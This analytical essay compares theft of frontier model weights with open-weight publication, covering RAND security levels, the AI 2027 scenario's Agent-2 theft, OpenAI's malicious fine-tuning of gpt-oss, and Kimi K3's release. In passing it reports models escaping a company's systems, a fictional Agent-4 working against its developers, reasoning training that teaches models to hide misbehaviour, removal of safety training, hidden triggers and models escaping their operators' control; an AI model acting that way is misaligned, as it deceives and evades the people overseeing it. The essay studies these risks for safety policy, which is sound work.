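Even SL3 may be too high a rating. According to Attack Surface AI, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. Reaching a model is much less serious than copying its weights, because Anthropic could still cut the group off. But RAND's SL3 calls for suppliers to be about as secure as the company itself, so it should prevent this sort of break-in.

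The forecasters behind the scenario doubt the SL3 rating for another reason. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic do not deserve it because neither company is yet secure against its own AI agents, though it says that weight security alone may be better. RAND's list of insiders includes only people, but a company's models now work inside its systems as employees do, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that they can get out.

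OpenAI's response improved its security against both models and thieves, since a barrier that stops a model from sending itself outside the company also makes it harder for a thief to take the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced better encryption and protection of weights, isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. The company also paused internal work on its Astra model that did not meet the new standard. By 18 August, it had removed shared services that might be vulnerable and begun redesigning its networks so that a single breach would not open a route to the internet. OpenAI acknowledged great cost and delay to its research, and it did not say which RAND security level the new measures reach.

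Outsiders have few ways to check such measures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack independent audits, but credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits.

Before Anthropic replaced its old security standards, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* predicted that no company would be able to protect its weights from states by the time it expected AI to speed up research dramatically. This has proved right for Anthropic, which has since met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, while the reviews put its security at SL3 or slightly lower.

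### How AI hacking changes the odds

RAND's experts estimated what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND warned that some scores might change substantially. AI models have since become far better at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared what the model could do. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as the first time an AI company had done this with a new model. In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks for them without human help.

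RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they stop, so a company's level can fall as attackers improve, even if its defences stay the same. The classes of attacker differ mainly in money, staff and expertise. A criminal group with a model that does the work of a hundred skilled hackers may be able to attempt operations that previously only a state could carry out. SL3 would then require more than RAND listed for it.

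AI will probably not help equally with all nine categories of attack. It can search software for flaws and write convincing messages to employees, but it is less useful for getting into a building or placing a spy on the staff. Someone who looks only at progress in AI hacking might therefore overestimate how much better software would protect a company whose main weakness is its people.

Defenders use the same models. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, and Anthropic's limited release gave defenders time to fix flaws before others got a similar model. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) notes that a language model agent found and repaired a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, in 2024. But defenders have the advantage only while attackers lack the best models, so stealing one would help attackers with their next theft.

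On balance the odds of theft have probably risen, although this evidence concerns hacking in general and doesn't measure attempts to steal weights. The change is likely to be smallest for the strongest states, which could probably already get into a company at SL3. In Dean's 2024 poll, 78% of participants expected a state to steal an American frontier model before 2030.

The change could be larger for weaker groups. If many more of them became able to steal weights, the actors who might steal a model would be more like those who could download a published one. Banerjee thinks weak groups are very unlikely to manage this and is more worried about states. The distinction between theft and publication therefore holds for now, but a developer that publishes a model with strong hacking skills weakens it for everyone else.

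### What a thief gets and lacks

To run a model, someone who has its weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND thinks a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. In 2024, it estimated that running such a model costs less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

A thief who takes only the weights does not get the developer's code, data or know-how, or the next version of the model. Developers now update their models often, so stolen weights start to fall behind immediately unless the thief can improve them.

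Banerjee finds several of the obvious motives for stealing such a file weak. A thief would make little money selling access to the public, since the developer has more chips and lower costs. Another state might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but an equally good open-weight model would be free, and the best ones may be only months behind. Selling or publishing the model could also expose the thief, because the developer might have trained it to give a particular response to a secret phrase and could use that phrase to identify a copy.

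Banerjee makes one exception to the view that weights reveal little know-how. If the developer had trained the model on its internal documents, a thief could ask the model what they contain. The strongest motive for theft is to get an unreleased model that speeds up research. If the model made the developer's research five times faster, a lagging country could use it to speed up its own.

Such a thief would still need know-how, but may already have it. Banerjee notes that anyone able to steal the weights has probably also stolen many of the developer's secrets, which are much easier to steal. According to Dean, the most valuable new research ideas from a month's work might fit in about a kilobyte of text, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. In late 2024, around 1,000 employees at a leading company had fairly broad access to such ideas, and many could probably write them down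 from memory.

According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, protecting these insights from capable states might take isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes.

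A thief who steals a model's weights still needs computing power to run it. The stolen model in the scenario takes up about three terabytes, so holding one copy takes 38 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Those 38 chips can serve many requests at once, but an automated research force needs thousands of such groups, plus more chips to test its ideas. Later in the scenario, the leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 AI researchers and 25% to run their experiments. A thief with the same model and a tenth of the chips could run about a tenth of the researchers and a tenth of the experiments.

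### The theft of Agent-2

The scenario's leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its main Chinese rival is DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues use a progress multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up research. With a multiplier of 3, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The overall pace does not triple, because algorithms account for about half of overall progress and the rest comes from more computing power.

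In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is 1.5 times as fast by mid-2026 because of its best model, Agent-1. DeepCent, a Chinese company, is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. Chinese intelligence thinks it can probably steal OpenBrain's weights only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders decide to wait for a better model instead of stealing Agent-1 now, even though OpenBrain's defences will improve in the meantime.

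In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2 in January 2027, which it keeps for internal research. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at choosing them. It triples the speed of algorithmic progress. In February, Chinese spies and hackers copy its weights in under two hours with an insider's help. A monitoring system running on Agent-1 detects an unusual transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House.

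DeepCent can't use its prize immediately. According to *AI 2027*, it has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, spread over more and weaker chips of different kinds that are hard to run together. Agent-2 itself helps to fix this, and within about a month DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans do. The multipliers in Dean's supplement then develop as follows:

| | OpenBrain | DeepCent | DeepCent as a share of OpenBrain |
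|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 (before the theft) | 2 | 1.5 | 75% |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The theft keeps DeepCent close to OpenBrain for a few months. Without it, DeepCent's multiplier would have been 30% of OpenBrain's by April if it had stayed at 1.5, though it would probably have improved somewhat. By then OpenBrain has built Agent-3, which DeepCent lacks, and DeepCent's multiplier falls again relative to OpenBrain's. By August DeepCent is working at half OpenBrain's overall pace, mainly because of its chip shortage, according to the scenario. DeepCent has about 10% of the world's AI computing power, compared with 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies together.

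OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent shrinks from six months in mid-2026 to two months in August 2027, but it grows when measured in research progress. Six months at a multiplier of 1.5 equal nine months of ordinary human research, while two months at multipliers between 10 and 25 equal 20 to 50 months. The theft therefore reduces the time by which DeepCent trails, but does not stop OpenBrain's models from pulling ahead in capability.

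The two-month gap also affects safety in the scenario. In September and October 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that the newer Agent-4 is working against the company, and some of them want to stop using it. Their opponents reply that DeepCent is just two months behind. The theft is harmful partly because it gives OpenBrain a reason not to slow down when it most needs to.

### What the forecasters have revised

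Kokotajlo and colleagues presented 2027 as the most likely single year for AI to surpass human experts, though their median dates were later. In July 2025 they pushed back their median coding forecast by a year and a half. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of this delay, moving Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

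In August 2026 the forecasters graded the scenario and estimated that AI had progressed at 70% to 90% of the speed it predicted. At 75%, coding would be fully automated in mid-2027, while the scenario placed a similar milestone in March 2027. They found that the early-2026 chapter on coding had held up well, and that a 12% estimate for China's share of computing power still looked reasonable.

The scenario's chapter in which China wakes up to AI had not come true. China did not seem to have merged its AI projects, and the forecasters thought they would have heard if it had. This weakens the story of the theft, because the thief needs computing power in one place. Without a merger, a stolen model would go to one company with a fraction of the chips, or to several companies that each had to learn to run it. The forecasters also put the Chinese lag at about four months on a measure that combines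 many benchmarks, though they suspected the true gap was wider. If the lag is four months, China would gain less from theft than it does in the scenario.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has reached SL3 by mid-2026, and China still breaches its security. AI 2027 expresses doubt that real companies will reach SL3 by then, so they may be slightly easier targets than OpenBrain.

### The same model, published

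If OpenBrain published Agent-2 in February 2027 instead of having it stolen, DeepCent would get the same file on about the same date and run it on the same chips. It would gain roughly as much on OpenBrain as it did from the theft, and its multiplier should again be about 4 to OpenBrain's 5 in April and 10 to OpenBrain's 25 in August. Publication would be slightly better for DeepCent, because it could use help from outside developers and would not have to wonder whether its copy was complete.

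Publication also helps every other company with many chips. The scenario's other American companies together have about 50% of the world's computing power, more than OpenBrain and DeepCent combined. In the original story, they don't release models close to Agent-2's level until July, five months after the theft. If Agent-2's weights were published instead, they could use the model itself in February.

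DeepCent would then lose the advantage that the theft had given it over these companies. The theft moves it ahead of every American company except OpenBrain, but if many others could download the same model, DeepCent would have about a tenth of the world's chips and no model that its competitors lacked. Russia, which tries and fails to steal Agent-2 in the scenario, would get it too, though it has no strong AI project of its own to use it in.

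Publishing Agent-2 would increase the number of serious competitors in AI research from two to perhaps half a dozen, because only groups with very large clusters could turn it into something stronger. Publication is better than the theft if the main danger is that one state gains a model its rivals lack, but worse if the danger is that the whole field moves faster than anyone can make the models safe, because it speeds up companies with half of the world's chips that the theft does not help. In the scenario's later chapters, most of the disaster comes from speed, which counts against publication.

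Publishing the weights and having them stolen differ much more in their other harms. Agent-2 is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and if its weights were published, anyone who could afford a few dozen chips could run it, including criminals who could never have stolen it from OpenBrain.

What OpenBrain learns also differs. In the original story it notices the theft on the same morning, but this is optimistic. Ten security professionals whom Dean polled in January 2025 gave the American government on average a 46.9% chance of learning within a month that a state had stolen frontier weights in 2027. Dean raised this a little for the scenario. It is therefore worth comparing publication with a theft that nobody notices:

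| | Unnoticed theft | Theft noticed at once | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's belief about its lead in August | Six months | Two months | Two months |
| What it knows about who has Agent-2 | Nobody outside, as far as it knows | DeepCent, and perhaps others | Anyone may have it |
| What it learns about its own security | Nothing | That a state can get in | Nothing |
| Its likely response | It carries on as before | It tightens security with government help | It plans for a smaller lead |

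After an unnoticed theft, OpenBrain would plan with a lead that it no longer had. Suppose it wanted to pause for four months to investigate Agent-4. If it believed its lead was six months, it would seem to have time. But if the real lead was two months, a rival working at half OpenBrain's pace would catch up just as the pause ended, and OpenBrain would not expect this. If Agent-2's weights were published instead, OpenBrain would know what DeepCent had, could run the same model to test its abilities, and could estimate DeepCent's speed from its number of chips. Network defenders could also use Agent-2 to look for the flaws that attackers would find with it.

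Theft, unlike publication, reveals that OpenBrain's security is weak. In the original story, the government responds to the theft by sending military and intelligence staff to help protect the company. OpenBrain also closes most of the connections through which someone could copy a large file, which makes later models harder to steal. If OpenBrain had published Agent-2 instead, China would still have its spies inside the company and could save for Agent-3 what it believed to be its only chance at theft.

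## gpt-oss, 2025: testing a model before a release that cannot be undone

A developer that plans to publish a model, unlike one whose model gets stolen, can first find out how much harm outsiders could do with it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the two open-weight models it released on 5 August 2025. The larger one runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Before the release, OpenAI trained copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, but it did no such training for AI research.

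### Training a model to do harm

Developers of earlier open-weight models estimated harm mainly by counting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could do after retraining it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes OpenAI's alternative, called malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its general ability. OpenAI then trained the model in biology and hacking. For biology, the model learned to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, including some about laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted mistakes. For hacking, it trained on 264 practice puzzles that involve breaking into a small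 system to find a hidden piece of text.

These methods stand in for an attacker who could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but who has technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of several million dollars. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that is about $4 million, which such an attacker could afford. The attacker must therefore be held back mostly by a lack of expertise, data and money for failed attempts.

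OpenAI compared the result with its own closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below the High level of its Preparedness Framework. For biology, it also compared the result with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests.

| Test of the maliciously trained gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
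|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on the rest | Clearly ahead on one, level or slightly ahead on the rest |
| SecureBio's biology tests | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | 3 points worse | Not compared |
| Five simulated network intrusions | Neither solved any without help | Not compared |

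The training helped much more in biology than in hacking, partly because the original model had refused some biology questions but no hacking questions. In hacking, the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too early, and practice on puzzles did little to fix these problems.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either area. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored about as well, so the release would add little to what attackers had. It cited both findings in its decision to publish.

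OpenAI probably underestimated the other open models in its comparison because it did not maliciously train them, which made the comparison cautious in that respect. But a developer can pass this kind of comparison repeatedly while the danger grows. If ten releases each score three points higher than the best open model before them, each adds little, but together they add 30 points. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and recommends that developers also consider absolute risk.

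The comparison with o3 was informative because o3 was below High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra is at Critical in hacking, so a rule that allowed any open release weaker than the developer's best closed model would now allow some very dangerous ones.

OpenAI also asked outsiders to review its methods. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. OpenAI had asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. METR reviewed only the methods and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance but did not disclose them, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have stopped the release.

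### The missing worst-case test for AI research

For AI self-improvement, the third area that the Preparedness Framework tracks, OpenAI tested only the ordinary models. It used three tests:

- SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix reported faults in real software. The larger gpt-oss model solved 62.4% at its highest reasoning setting.
- OpenAI PRs asks a model to reproduce code changes that OpenAI's employees had made. The gpt-oss models scored two percentage points below o4-mini, a smaller closed model.
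- PaperBench asks a model to replicate published AI research from scratch. OpenAI used ten of its 20 papers.

OpenAI found that gpt-oss was no advance over its closed models, since o3 and o4-mini had the best results on all three tests. None of the tests measures how well a model chooses research problems, because each gives the model its goal.

OpenAI left out malicious training in this area for two reasons. The model was not close to the High threshold, and a little extra training was unlikely to improve its ability to carry out long tasks by itself. The hacking results support the second reason, since the model's general weaknesses also limited malicious training there. The decision looks sensible for this model, but the reasons would not apply to a model close to the threshold.

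The tests also assumed the wrong attacker for AI research, one with a few million dollars to spend. States and companies with large clusters can spend far more. METR points out that OpenAI did not ask it to consider actors with more resources, and gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result. This would be ordinary in AI research, because laboratories routinely build on each other's published models.

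A worst-case test of research ability could use the same method but assume a richer attacker. The developer would train a copy of the model on short research problems that can be scored automatically, such as reaching a given accuracy with less computing time. It would then give the copy the tools of an automated laboratory, including software that launches experiments, keeps records and divides the work among many instances of the model. Finally, it would test the copy on problems not used in training and compare it with the best available open model, given the same training and tools, to find out what the release would add.

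The measurement could be cheap. The research-taste test by Jaffe and Sherburn has eight tasks with up to 40 hours of chip time each. Five attempts at every task would take up to 1,600 hours, or about $3,200 at $2 an hour, plus the cost of running the models. Most of the money would go to the training and the tools. The developer would also need to decide in advance at what score it would stop the release.

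A reassuring test result could still become outdated once outsiders had better tools and training methods, as in the case of Llama 3 405B. OpenAI lists its simple tools and small training sets among the reasons it may have underestimated gpt-oss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model becomes dangerous when it uses experimental computing time twice as efficiently as the best human experts, and that on the day of release it is 0.8 times as efficient as they are. If outsiders' improvements raise its efficiency by 50% a year, it will reach the dangerous level in a little over two years. The developer of a closed model could repeat the test every few months and restrict access in time, whereas a developer that had published the weights could repeat the test but then only warn people.

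Testers should therefore state how long the result of a release test has to hold. Zhang lists six attributes of an attacker that testers should specify beforehand, including the time horizon. OpenAI specified its attacker's skills, data and money, but not how long the attacker could wait for better methods.

### Copies, patches and monitoring

The larger gpt-oss file is about 61 gibibytes, which takes roughly an hour and a half to download over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection. OpenAI released the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives irrevocable permission to copy, change and redistribute them, so it could not demand the copies back even if it knew where they were.

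A publisher still has some influence after release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and that developers can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. A replacement works for people who want the safer version, but someone exploiting a flaw has good reason to keep the old file.

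People also build new models from a published one, and those models can inherit its faults. Casper and colleagues describe long chains in which developers in different countries modify and redistribute a model. Anyone along the chain can introduce harmful behaviour, such as a hidden trigger, and it becomes hard to tell who is responsible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

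The developer also loses the ability to see how people use the model. OpenAI can see little more than download counts for the copies of gpt-oss on other people's machines. Researchers are working on ways to trace a model's ancestry and to place identifying marks in its weights, but a determined person can get around these methods.

OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss easier for others to monitor. Models like gpt-oss write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI avoided training the reasoning to look acceptable, because such training can teach a model to hide what it is doing. Operators of gpt-oss can therefore monitor its reasoning, but no one can make them do so.

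### How much fine-tuning removes

Researchers showed early on that safety training is cheap to undo. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that removed it from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test since then, *TamperBench*. They tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways, searching for the most damaging settings each time. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 for no help to 1 for full and convincing help, and counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 under the most damaging attack. Most of the models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, but a few trials on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

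Five of the 21 models had training meant to resist tampering. The best of these had a worst score 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's, but it got only about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the original. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven such defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some worked much better against a weak attack that used little training and few harmful examples. In the best case, the defence reduced the harm score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Tamper-resistant training may therefore protect against careless fine-tuning, which matters because even harmless training data can weaken refusals.

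In experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, leaving dangerous material out of the original training data was more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added afterwards. OpenAI had less success when it roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained without this reduction. Casper and colleagues infer that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science, and that the details of the method matter.

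*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports tests of Llama 3 models of different sizes. With safeguards in place, measured dangerous ability was about the same across sizes. Without safeguards, it rose with size, so a test with safeguards in place would be most misleading for the strongest models.

Much of this doesn't apply to AI research, because models don't normally refuse to help with it. An attacker therefore has no refusals to remove, and a test of the ordinary model measures its research ability better than its ability in biology. The test can still underestimate what the model could do with extra training and better tools. Fine-tuning may also weaken the training that keeps a model honest and obedient while it works alone, but these experiments measured refusals, so they don't show how easily that happens.

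### The same stages in a theft

| | Publication | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case tests | The developer can run them first and cancel the release | The developer may have tested the model, but the result cannot stop the copying |
| Version that leaves | The one that the developer chose and prepared | Whichever one the thief can reach |
| Outside review | Possible before the release | Possible only as part of the developer's general testing |
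| Corrected version | Reaches the users who want it | Does not reach the thief, unless the thief steals again |
| Recall | Impossible in practice | Possible only if the authorities find every copy in time |

Publication has the advantage in the first three rows. Theft has a slight advantage in the last, because a criminal's single copy could in principle be found, unlike millions of downloads.

These tests create models worth stealing. To learn what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, OpenAI made versions that did not refuse harmful requests and had extra skills in biology and hacking, and it kept them private. Anyone who stole one would have a more dangerous model than the one OpenAI published. A similar test for AI research would produce an even more valuable model, so a developer should guard it more closely than the model it plans to release, or delete it after the test.

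The chance to test a model before release helps only if the developer uses it and would act on a bad result. OpenAI used that chance for biology and hacking, although outsiders do not know which results it would have counted as bad. For AI research, releasing gpt-oss was defensible mainly because the ordinary model was weak at it. If a developer published a model that was strong at AI research after the same ordinary tests, it would know little more about what outsiders could make of the model than if someone had stolen it.

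### Models run by strangers

Tests for misuse don't cover the danger that a model might escape the control of the people running it. Most research on controlling AI assumes an operator who wants to stay in control and will take some precautions. People who download a model need not take any, nobody is responsible for monitoring them, and some may deliberately give the model destructive goals.

Publishing a model is probably much more likely than theft to lead to someone losing control of it, because many more groups would have it. If 3,000 groups can run a research-capable model on a dangerous scale, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control of it, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. If a single thief has the model, with the same chance of an accident, the risk is 0.1%. A thief might be more reckless than the average downloader, but would have to be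 hundreds of times more likely to lose control for the two risks to be equal.

The best reply is that far fewer than 3,000 groups could do this. A runaway model needs many chips to improve itself quickly, and only a few companies and states, most of them known, own large clusters. Cloud companies could check who rents their chips. The strongest developers would also have better models than the published one. If they kept those models under control, they could use them to find software flaws first and to detect and stop misbehaving copies.

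The reply reduces the danger but leaves no one responsible for dealing with it. Police, intelligence services and a company's own security staff will look for a thief, but no comparable body watches lawful copies of a published model. The reply also depends on the published model being well behind the best closed ones, as gpt-oss was. It weakens as open models approach the frontier, and weakens further if better algorithms reduce the number of chips a runaway model would need.

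## Kimi K3, 2026: who gains when a near-frontier model is published

OpenAI could defend publishing gpt-oss partly because the model was weak at AI research and well behind OpenAI's best closed models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, was much closer to the frontier, including on tests of AI research. Its release started a public dispute about whether governments should restrict open weights. The release is also a good case for studying who gains from publication and how much.

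### A release in two stages

Moonshot AI opened K3 to users on 16 July through its own website and API, and promised the weights by 27 July. In its launch post, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the company conceded that K3 trailed the strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but claimed that it beat every other model it tested. Three days later, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

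The 11 days between the two stages let outsiders test the model before the release became permanent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured K3's hacking ability and reported on 23 July that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. The institutes had no power to block the release, and Moonshot published the weights four days later, as planned.

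On 27 July, in addition to the weights, Moonshot released a technical report on its training methods, a library that speeds up communication between chips during training, and a system for running many AI agents in isolated test environments. In a statement printed in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*, the company said it hoped these tools would help others train their next models. A thief who copied only the weights would get none of this, so the K3 release was more useful to a laboratory trying to build a stronger model than a theft of the same weights would have been.

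K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them for each piece of text it produces. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), or about half the size of the fictional Agent-2. Downloading it takes around 35 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Holding the file in memory takes at least 20 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 at early 2025 prices. A single large server with newer chips can also run it. People without such hardware can use K3 through a company that hosts it.

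K3 is not especially cheap to run. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) contrasts this with DeepSeek R1, which its developer had sold at a steep discount to American models. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) found that K3 cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of office work and took nearly an hour per task.

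### K3's scores on AI research and long software tasks

K3's general results were uneven. Artificial Analysis placed it level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on an index of many tests. The Decoder reported that it ranked first in web-page coding, based on human votes, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics questions on which some American models came close to 90%.

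K3's results on AI research were stronger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the technical description published with the weights, gives scores on two tests of machine-learning research and two of long software projects. In PostTrainBench, the model must improve a small language model by training it further. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was among the best open-weight models before K3.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
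|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench (AI research) | 36.6 | 41.4 | 34.6 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 34.3 |
| MLS-Bench-Lite (AI research) | 48.3 | 49.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 | 35.5 | 40.4 |
| SWE-Marathon (long software tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| FrontierSWE (long software tasks) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 | 64.9 | 67.3 |

K3 came second to Fable 5 on three of the tests and first on SWE-Marathon. Fable 5 switched to a fallback on 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks, which may have lowered its score. The models also used different software tools, and Moonshot took some of its competitors' scores from other sources, so differences of two or three points probably mean little.

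Moonshot also used K3 in its own research. In one test, each model had up to 24 hours to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. K3 did about as well as Fable 5 and much better than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Late in K3's development, an early version of it did most of the team's kernel work. This is a modest example of the loop that Chan and colleagues describe, in which a model helps build its successor. Anyone with the weights can now use K3 for the same purpose.

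An independent measure of K3's ability to complete long tasks would be useful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. By mid-August METR had listed no figure for K3, and it warned that its tasks no longer gave reliable figures above 16 hours.

### How many months open models trail

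If open models trail closed ones by a few months, guarding a closed model's weights keeps its capabilities from others for about that long. Before K3, American officials and executives took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models by their hacking ability. It matches each open model to the closed model that performed about as well and counts the months between their releases. The tests were 70 short tasks and simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. Epoch AI, a research group, instead combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. It tracks hacking separately and reports that result in *Open-weight models*.

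| Source | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated attacks on networks | Up to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, for the best open model | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. It made its later estimate before K3's weights were out. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, but this is a less direct measure of the gap between open and closed models, since some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

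The joint test of K3 showed that a model can be near the frontier in one area and well behind in another. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average.

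None of these estimates measures AI research, but Moonshot's scores allow a rough estimate that does. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, was the only closed model ahead of K3 on PostTrainBench, so closed models had passed K3's level less than two months before Moonshot published the weights. But the blogger thezvi argued in *On Kimi K3* that K3's benchmark scores overstated its practical ability and that its provisional score on Epoch AI's index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend. The leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so comparisons with public models understate how far ahead their own researchers are.

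### Kimi K3.1 Pro and other open releases

On 23 October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version made by training K3 further. It has the same number of weights, 2.8 trillion. On *JFinBench* (2026), a set of questions from Japanese finance exams, it scored 3.5 points higher than K3. In principle, any company with K3's weights and enough chips could have made a similar improvement, or one that Moonshot would not have wanted.

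*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) announced the release on 5 November. A thief would not make such a change for the public's benefit. But K3 is still available, with the skills that AISI and CAISI measured.

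American and European companies publish large models too. Tunguz (2026) lists Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that the American company Thinking Machines released on 15 July, the day before K3's launch. The French company Mistral has published Large 4, which has about a trillion weights. A Chinese model from DeepSeek with roughly half as many weights outscored Large 4 on *JFinBench*.

Smaller models may matter more to people with few chips. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a model with 375 billion weights that scored close to two smaller closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on a test of using software tools. At one byte per weight, it would fit on five H100 chips, a quarter of the number K3 needs.

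### What each recipient gained

What publication gave each group depends on its substitutes, the other models it could already use.

Among states, those with large data centres but no leading laboratory gained most. American companies might refuse to serve them, and their best substitute had been an older open model such as GLM-5.2. K3 beat GLM-5.2 by about two points on PostTrainBench and eight on MLS-Bench-Lite, and by much more on one test of long software tasks. It also came with the technical report and the training tools. The Chinese government probably gained nothing, since it could have obtained the model from a Chinese company anyway. The United States already had better models, though its laboratories could study Moonshot's methods.

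Companies could already buy access to a similarly capable model, Opus 4.8, at a similar cost. Publishing K3 gave them more control, because they can run it on their own machines, adapt it, and keep using it if Moonshot changes its plans. The licence lets companies use K3 internally and build it into their products, with separate terms for some other uses. AI developers with large clusters gained more, because they could train K3 further instead of training a model from scratch.

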